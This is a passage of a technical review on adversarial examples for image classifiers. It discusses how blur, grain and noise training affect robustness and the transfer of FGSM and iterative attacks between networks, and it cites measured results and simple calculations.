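The agreement is suggestive, but the two studies differ in other ways. Bernhard and colleagues changed the training images and added a filter, while Chang and colleagues did neither. A smoother activation function also makes the gradient change more gradually between nearby images, which could help transfer regardless of which frequencies the network prefers. Chang and colleagues never used the smoothed networks as targets, so they tested only one of the two directions in which Bernhard and colleagues found that transfer declined.

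### Blurring the finished adversarial image

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues measured how well a perturbation survives later changes to the image. They took the images that Inception v3 classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, then calculated the destruction rate, which is the share it classified correctly again after a further change. If an attack fools the network on 500 such images and blur restores the right answer on 200, the destruction rate is 40%.

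"Adversarial examples in the physical world" tested Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, and changes of brightness and contrast on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16/255. FGSM images survived best, and images from the iterative least-likely-class attack survived worst. Blur, noise and compression destroyed as many as 80–90% of the examples from iterative attacks, but none of the changes destroyed every example. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM examples. The paper gives the rates for each strength of blur only in graphs.

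The table gives the exact destruction rates, in per cent, for randomly chosen images that were printed and rephotographed. This process combines slight blur with noise, uneven lighting and distortion.

| ε | FGSM | I-FGSM | Iterative least-likely-class attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 12.5 | 40.4 | 72.2 |
| 8/255 | 33.3 | 52.1 | 86.3 |
| 4/255 | 46.7 | 52.4 | 90.3 |
| 2/255 | 61.1 | 71.7 | 82.1 |

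Each figure comes from an experiment with 102 images, and the attack had fooled the network on only some of them, so differences of a few points mean little. At ε = 16/255, the gap between FGSM and the iterative attacks is much larger than that. It grew further when Kurakin and colleagues selected images on which the attack had produced a confident wrong answer. The destruction rate was then 5.1% for FGSM and 60.0% for I-FGSM. They suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel changes that a camera does not preserve.

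The perturbation's size and smoothness probably matter too. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, while iterative attacks change many pixels by less. For one image, Zhou and colleagues averaged each perturbation over small neighbourhoods and summed the absolute values. The total was 37% larger for FGSM than for the iterative attack, so more of the FGSM perturbation would remain after a mild blur.

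The destruction rate can make a perturbation look more durable than it is. An image that is still misclassified after a blur counts as a surviving adversarial example, even if the blur alone would have caused the error. In the photograph test at ε = 16/255, printing and photographing the clean images used with FGSM lowered accuracy on them from 85.3% to 79.8%.

These measurements all used the same network as source and target, so they do not measure transfer between models. They do show that blur destroys iterative examples more readily than FGSM examples, so FGSM might lose less effectiveness against a low-pass target than Bernhard and colleagues' attack did.

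### Training on blurred photographs alone

No published experiment appears to have measured FGSM transfer between networks trained on sharp photographs and networks trained on Gaussian-blurred copies of them, with no filter applied at test time. Related studies have measured accuracy or robustness instead.

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* shows why such an experiment would need to check how easy each target is to fool directly. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) smoothed the MNIST digits with averaging windows of two to five pixels, then trained and tested a separate network on each version. Networks with ordinary training had nearly the same clean accuracy on every version, but the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under a PGD attack at ε = 0.3 fell significantly as the smoothing increased. The attacker used each network's own gradients, so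 these results concern robustness, not transfer.

Smoothing may cause this fall by creating grey pixels near 0.5, which a small change can push to either side. The original digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can undo any change of up to 0.3 by treating pixels above 0.5 as white and the rest as black. A result on CIFAR-10 supports this explanation. When Ding and colleagues pushed the colours towards their extremes, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%. Blurring a training set can therefore make the resulting network easier to fool, even though a blur step in front of a network weakens fine perturbations.

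Shao and colleagues replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which only a chosen band of frequencies kept its structure. Favouring low frequencies greatly changed the frequencies that PGD perturbations exploited, but made the networks only modestly more robust. Favouring a middle band, which people rely on to recognize objects, did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. This band runs from 28 to 56 cycles per image, or 0.125 to 0.25 cycles per pixel in an image 224 pixels wide. A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 keeps between 29% and 73% of the contrast in that band, so a network trained on mildly blurred photographs could still learn to use it.

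Training on blurred images also affects how well a network classifies blurred test images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), networks trained only on sharp images were about 20% accurate on test images blurred at σ = 2. Blurring 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to more than 80%. A target trained only on sharp images would therefore misclassify many blurred images even before an attack perturbs them. The result also suggests that networks trained on a photo collection with even a small share of blurred pictures may behave very differently from networks trained only on sharp ones.

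A linear model shows why training on blurred images may not produce gradients as smooth as those of a model with a blur step in front. Each training step changes the weights by a combination of training images. If those images contain no fine detail, training never alters the fine detail in the weights, which keeps its random starting values unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. The model's gradient then has a random high-frequency part that no other model shares. If this part had the same length as the low-frequency part, the gain on a sharp target in the earlier calculation would be 0.071, compared with 0.100 for the source with the blur step.

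Deep networks are not linear, and their random starting weights may matter less by the end of training. But the idea is easy to test with FGSM. An experimenter could make adversarial examples from a network trained on blurred photographs, with and without a matching blur step in front of it. If the blur step improved transfer to a target trained on sharp photographs, the network's high-frequency gradients had been using up part of the perturbation without helping it transfer.

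## What grain does to transfer

Grain makes a smooth picture rough, but it hides fine detail and can't restore what blur has removed. Adding grain to a blurred photograph of a cat, for example, roughens the fur without bringing back the whiskers. High-pass filtering is closer to the opposite of blur than grain is.

Grain and blur may affect training in similar ways. Independent pixel noise has equal power at every spatial frequency, while photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so noise obscures fine patterns but barely affects broad ones. If a pattern has power S and the noise at the same frequency has power N, the best linear estimate of the pattern multiplies the noisy signal by S / (S + N). A broad pattern with 100 times the noise's power keeps 99% of its strength, while a fine pattern with a tenth of the noise's power keeps 9%. A network trained on grainy pictures should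 therefore learn to discount fine detail, much as if its input were blurred.

### Clumped grain and fixed grain

This argument assumes that each pixel's noise is independent, but real film grain forms clumps, which shift its power towards lower frequencies. Suppose an experimenter blurs independent noise with σ = 1 pixel and rescales it to its original standard deviation of 0.1. The noise now typically moves the image by about 0.35 instead of 0.1 along a very smooth pattern, and by less than 0.003 along lines that alternate between light and dark at every pixel. Clumped grain would therefore hide the cat's stripes more than its whiskers, so a network trained on it might keep using fine detail.

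Whether the grain changes during training also matters. Researchers usually add fresh noise each time a network sees an image, so the network can't learn any one pattern of specks. In a collection of grainy photographs, each picture keeps the same specks on every pass, and a large network can memorize them. Nakkiran's black and white images had fixed pixel noise, and a ResNet18 that memorized the images' wrong labels became extremely vulnerable to adversarial examples. Results from training with fresh noise may therefore not hold for a grainy dataset.

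### What noise adds to the loss

Let L be the loss at an image x, g its gradient, and H the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change from place to place. For a small noise pattern n,

L(x + n) ≈ L(x) + g · n + ½ nᵀHn

If the noise is fresh and independent, with variance σ² in every pixel value, the middle term averages to zero because uphill and downhill moves are equally likely. In the last term, products of two different pixels' noise also average to zero, and each squared value averages σ². This leaves

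average loss ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

where the trace, tr(H), adds up the curvatures along all the pixel directions. Training on noisy images therefore penalizes curvature and favours a smoother loss. (With fixed noise, g · n need not average out for a given image, and the network can lower its training loss by fitting those specks.)

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2023) makes a similar argument about adversarial training. Near a minimum of the loss, the worst perturbation of L2 length r raises the loss by about ½r² times the largest curvature. If the loss curves in only one direction, training with noise of standard deviation 0.1 adds the same penalty as adversarial training with an L2 limit of 0.1. Away from a minimum, adversarial training also penalizes the slope, whose effect averages out under noise. Noise should therefore generally make a network less robust than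 adversarial training with an L2 limit equal to the noise's standard deviation.

### Why noise training need not stop FGSM

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.1 moves it by an L2 distance of about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5. The noise spreads this change over 3,072 perpendicular directions, so it typically moves the image by only 0.1 along any one direction, including the gradient.

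FGSM at 8/255 makes a smaller total change, of length 1.7, but nearly all of it is useful. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the distance moved along the gradient is

ε × √(2/π) × √3,072 = (8/255) × 0.80 × 55.4 ≈ 1.4

FGSM moves the image 14 times as far along the gradient as noise typically does. To match it, the noise would need a standard deviation larger than the whole range from black to white. On a 224-pixel colour image, the FGSM distance along the gradient grows to 9.7, while the typical distance for noise with σ = 0.1 stays at 0.1.

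The resulting penalty can be very weak, as the linear cat-and-dog model shows. For an image with a score of 0, the model gives each class a probability of one half. Noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average loss on that image by about 0.0004, while FGSM at 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.59, or 1,500 times as much. A network can therefore classify grainy images well and still be easy to fool with FGSM. Noise training can still help somewhat. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports results consistent with earlier findings that noise training can improve adversarial robustness.

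Noise training may offer more protection against a transferred attack, because a step computed on another model moves the image less far along the target's gradient. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141 between the gradients of a ResNet18 and a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. At that cosine, an FGSM step at 8/255 would move the image about 0.2 along the target's gradient. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image at least that far in the same direction about once in 40 draws, so the target's training would have included such shifts. This estimate is rough, because the local slope explains only part of transfer and noise training would change the target's gradient.

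### What noise-trained networks gain and lose

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how training on noisy images changes which frequencies a network responds to, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and added fresh Gaussian noise to the images at every training step, with a standard deviation drawn at random between 0 and 0.1. The average variance, and therefore the curvature penalty, is a third of what a constant 0.1 would give. They compared these networks with an ordinary one, one with a low-pass filter at its input and one trained on adversarial examples. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images and on damaged ones, averaged over five levels of damage.

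| Test images | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Low-pass filter | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 82.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 72.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 77.0 |

Noise training improved accuracy on shot noise by 25 percentage points and also helped with Gaussian blur. It lowered accuracy on fog by 18 points and on low-contrast images by 25. Fog and loss of contrast mainly alter low frequencies. The low-pass filter produced the same pattern of gains and losses, which supports the idea that grain and blur both make a network rely more on broad patterns.

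Yin and colleagues then added patterns of a single frequency to the test images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. When the researchers added very low-frequency noise of a fixed size, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained one. Noise training might therefore leave a network just as vulnerable to smooth perturbations, or make it more so.

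On ImageNet, with a maximum standard deviation of 0.4, accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 44.9% to 69.6%, but accuracy on foggy images fell from 57.2% to 47.4%. These corruptions were all random or fixed in advance, so the results don't measure resistance to a perturbation built from a gradient.

The frequency spectrum of the noise doesn't fully determine what a network learns from it. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Training with clumped grain could also have unexpected effects. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) tested noise whose correlations came from a network's own responses to altered images. Correlations from responses to images with Gaussian noise protected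 networks about as well as those from responses to adversarial images, particularly against white-box attacks.

*How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (Chan, Ong and Tan, 2022) left the training images unchanged and added a term to the training loss that favoured low or high frequencies in the network's gradients. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM examples, accuracy on foggy images was 63.0% without the term, 56.6% when it favoured low frequencies and 67.2% when it favoured high ones. The trade-off therefore doesn't require grain in the training images. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that a network's sensitivity to each frequency depends on its dataset, training method and architecture, so the same grain may affect two networks differently.

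### Slightly robust networks as sources

If noise training makes a source model slightly smoother and more robust, its adversarial examples might transfer better. The best evidence comes from a study of adversarial training, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021). Its source models were ResNet-50 networks that were trained on ImageNet to resist perturbations up to various L2 norms. The study used each source to perturb 1,000 images towards randomly chosen classes, with a 300-step attack that combined momentum, random image transformations and gradient smoothing. The table shows the percentage of images that four target models assigned to the chosen class at ε = 16/255.

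| L2 limit in the source's training | VGG-16 | ResNet50V2 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0 | 15.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 64.5 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

For the convolutional targets, a limit of about 0.1 worked best, and success fell as the limit rose further. For the transformers, ViT and CLIP, a somewhat more robust source worked best. Springer and colleagues also report that making the source slightly robust improved untargeted transfer to every convolutional target.

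They suggest that slightly robust networks use features that overlap with those of every ordinary network, while very robust ones ignore many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use. To test this, they altered images so that the source's last hidden layer responded to each as it would to a different photograph. They then measured how similar the target's responses to the altered image and that photograph were. For VGG-16, the cosine similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary source, 0.53 with a slightly robust one (limit 0.1) and 0.33 with a very robust one (limit 5).

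If both use the 0 to 1 pixel scale, the best limit for convolutional targets equals the distance that noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves an image along its gradient. Modest grain could therefore plausibly make a network a better source of transferable adversarial examples. But the attack was iterative and targeted, and nobody has shown that training with noise produces the same overlapping features.

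### Robust sources that transfer badly

Two recent studies have conflicting results for adversarial examples made on robust networks and tested on ordinary ones. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used four network designs as sources and eight larger networks as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with MIG, an iterative attack that averages gradients along a path from a black image and adds momentum. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks on 163 targets. Their "defended" networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks built to resist attack.

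The table gives average error rates in per cent. "Robust" covers both adversarially trained and defended networks. The ranges show the results for three defended sources with different levels of robustness.

| Source → target | Awad, ImageNet, 16/255 | Fenaux, ImageNet, 4/255 | Fenaux, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 67.1 | 57.4 | 77.4 |
| Robust → ordinary | 73.4 | 29.6 to 32.4 | 20.7 to 28.2 |
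| Ordinary → robust | 51.9 | 30.0 | 14.8 |
| Robust → robust | 86.8 | 31.8 to 32.7 | 19.4 to 21.3 |

Both studies found that robust sources were better than ordinary ones at fooling robust targets. Against ordinary targets, robust sources were slightly better in Awad and colleagues' experiment and much worse in Fenaux and colleagues'. Fenaux and colleagues' ordinary targets misclassified 24.2% of ImageNet images and 6.0% of CIFAR-10 images without an attack, so the robust sources added few errors on ImageNet.

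The studies use different attacks, networks and perturbation sizes, but the strength of the robust training may also explain part of the disagreement. RobustBench tests its ImageNet networks at 4/255, which allows an L2 change of up to about 6 on a 224-pixel colour image. That is 60 times the limit that worked best in Springer and colleagues' experiments. The larger ε in Awad and colleagues' study may also have favoured robust sources. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, an adversarially trained source beat an ordinary one against VGG16 by 3.5 points at 4/255 and by 35 points at 16/255.

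A result from Fenaux and colleagues fits this explanation. They tested LGV, an attack that first retrains the source model at a high learning rate. When LGV started from their most robust CIFAR-10 source, it caused ordinary target models to make errors on 95.5% of images. They suspect that the retraining undid much of the source's robustness.

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether a source's robustness predicts how well its examples transfer. They ranked the defended CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under direct attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten to attack the others. The correlations for the nine attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness was not a significant factor.

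This result doesn't contradict Springer and colleagues, because every source and target was already defended and the comparison left out the very slight robustness that worked best in their study. With only ten sources, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship. A peak in the middle of the range would also produce a low correlation.

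### Grain as a change in the training distribution

Grain also makes the source model's training images differ from the target's. Zhang and colleagues argue that how well adversarial examples transfer depends on both the smoothness of the source's loss and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. In their view, mild adversarial training helps because it quickly makes the source smoother while reducing gradient similarity only slightly. Stronger training adds little more smoothness but continues to reduce similarity. They attribute the loss of similarity to the shift in training distribution.

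They tested this idea with four common ways of altering training data. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels, Cutout masks part of an image, and label smoothing makes labels less certain. They trained ResNet18 source models on CIFAR-10 and used them to craft PGD attacks on ordinary networks. With perturbations limited to 8/255, examples from an ordinary source fooled VGG16 71.4% of the time. This fell to 15.7% with the strongest CutMix, 27.6% with the strongest Mixup, 46.8% with the strongest label smoothing and 53.1% with the strongest Cutout. The weakest Cutout made almost no difference, at 71.9%.

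Cutout was the only one of the four methods that did not change the labels, and it reduced gradient similarity least. Grain does not change the labels either, so mild grain may also do little harm. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test Gaussian noise. Most of their image alterations made the CIFAR-10 networks less smooth, whereas noise should make them smoother. Penalizing large input gradients, which smooths the network without changing the data, raised the success rate to 93.2%.

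Training the source and target on similarly altered images did not always improve transfer. For a VGG16 target trained with Mixup, the gradient cosine between source and target was 0.160 with a Mixup source and 0.038 with an ordinary one. But untargeted examples from the Mixup source fooled the target 54.4% of the time, compared with 69.3% for examples from the ordinary source. Matching the target's grain might therefore align the gradients better without producing the best source.

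Similarity may matter more for FGSM, which uses a single gradient, than it did for PGD in these tests. An attacker can also smooth a source model's gradient without retraining the model. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves that averaging gradients over copies of an image with added Gaussian noise produces a gradient that changes more slowly between nearby images. An attack that uses this average is no longer plain FGSM, and its success would not show how training on grainy images affects transfer.

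### Predictions for clean and grainy training sets

No one appears to have published a test of FGSM transfer between networks trained on clean photographs and networks trained on grainy copies of them. The predictions below therefore rest on calculations and on experiments with other attacks or other kinds of training. They assume that the grain is fresh, independent noise and that the attack starts from clean images.

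| Source → target | Expected FGSM success | Closest tested case |
|---|---|---|
| Clean → grainy | Lower than clean → clean | Ordinary sources fooled robust targets less often (Awad and colleagues; Fenaux and colleagues) |
| Slightly grainy → clean | Similar to clean → clean, or higher | Slightly robust sources transferred better (Springer and colleagues) |
| Very grainy → clean | Lower than slightly grainy → clean | Transfer fell when the source became too robust (Springer and colleagues) |
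| Grainy → equally grainy | Higher than clean → grainy | Robust sources fooled robust targets more often than ordinary ones did (Awad and colleagues; Fenaux and colleagues) |

The prediction for clean sources and grainy targets has the most support, because Yin and colleagues showed directly that training with noise makes a network less sensitive to high frequencies, where an ordinary network's perturbation has much of its power. The prediction for slightly grainy sources is much less certain. It holds only if training with noise has the same benefits as mild adversarial training, and if the gain seen with a targeted, iterative attack also appears with a single untargeted step.

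If grain and blur both make networks rely on broad patterns, FGSM examples made on a grain-trained network should transfer better to a blur-trained network than examples made on a sharp-trained network do. That result would point to a shared reliance on low frequencies rather than to similarity between training images, because grainy and blurred photographs look less like each other than either looks like the originals. Clumped grain should weaken the effect because it hides less of the finest detail.

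Grain causes errors by itself, so an experiment that attacks grainy photographs instead of clean ones would need to correct for them. On shot noise, these errors came to 32% for Yin and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 8% for their noise-trained one. Without this correction, the gap would make transfer from networks trained on grainy images to networks trained on clean ones look stronger than transfer in the other direction.
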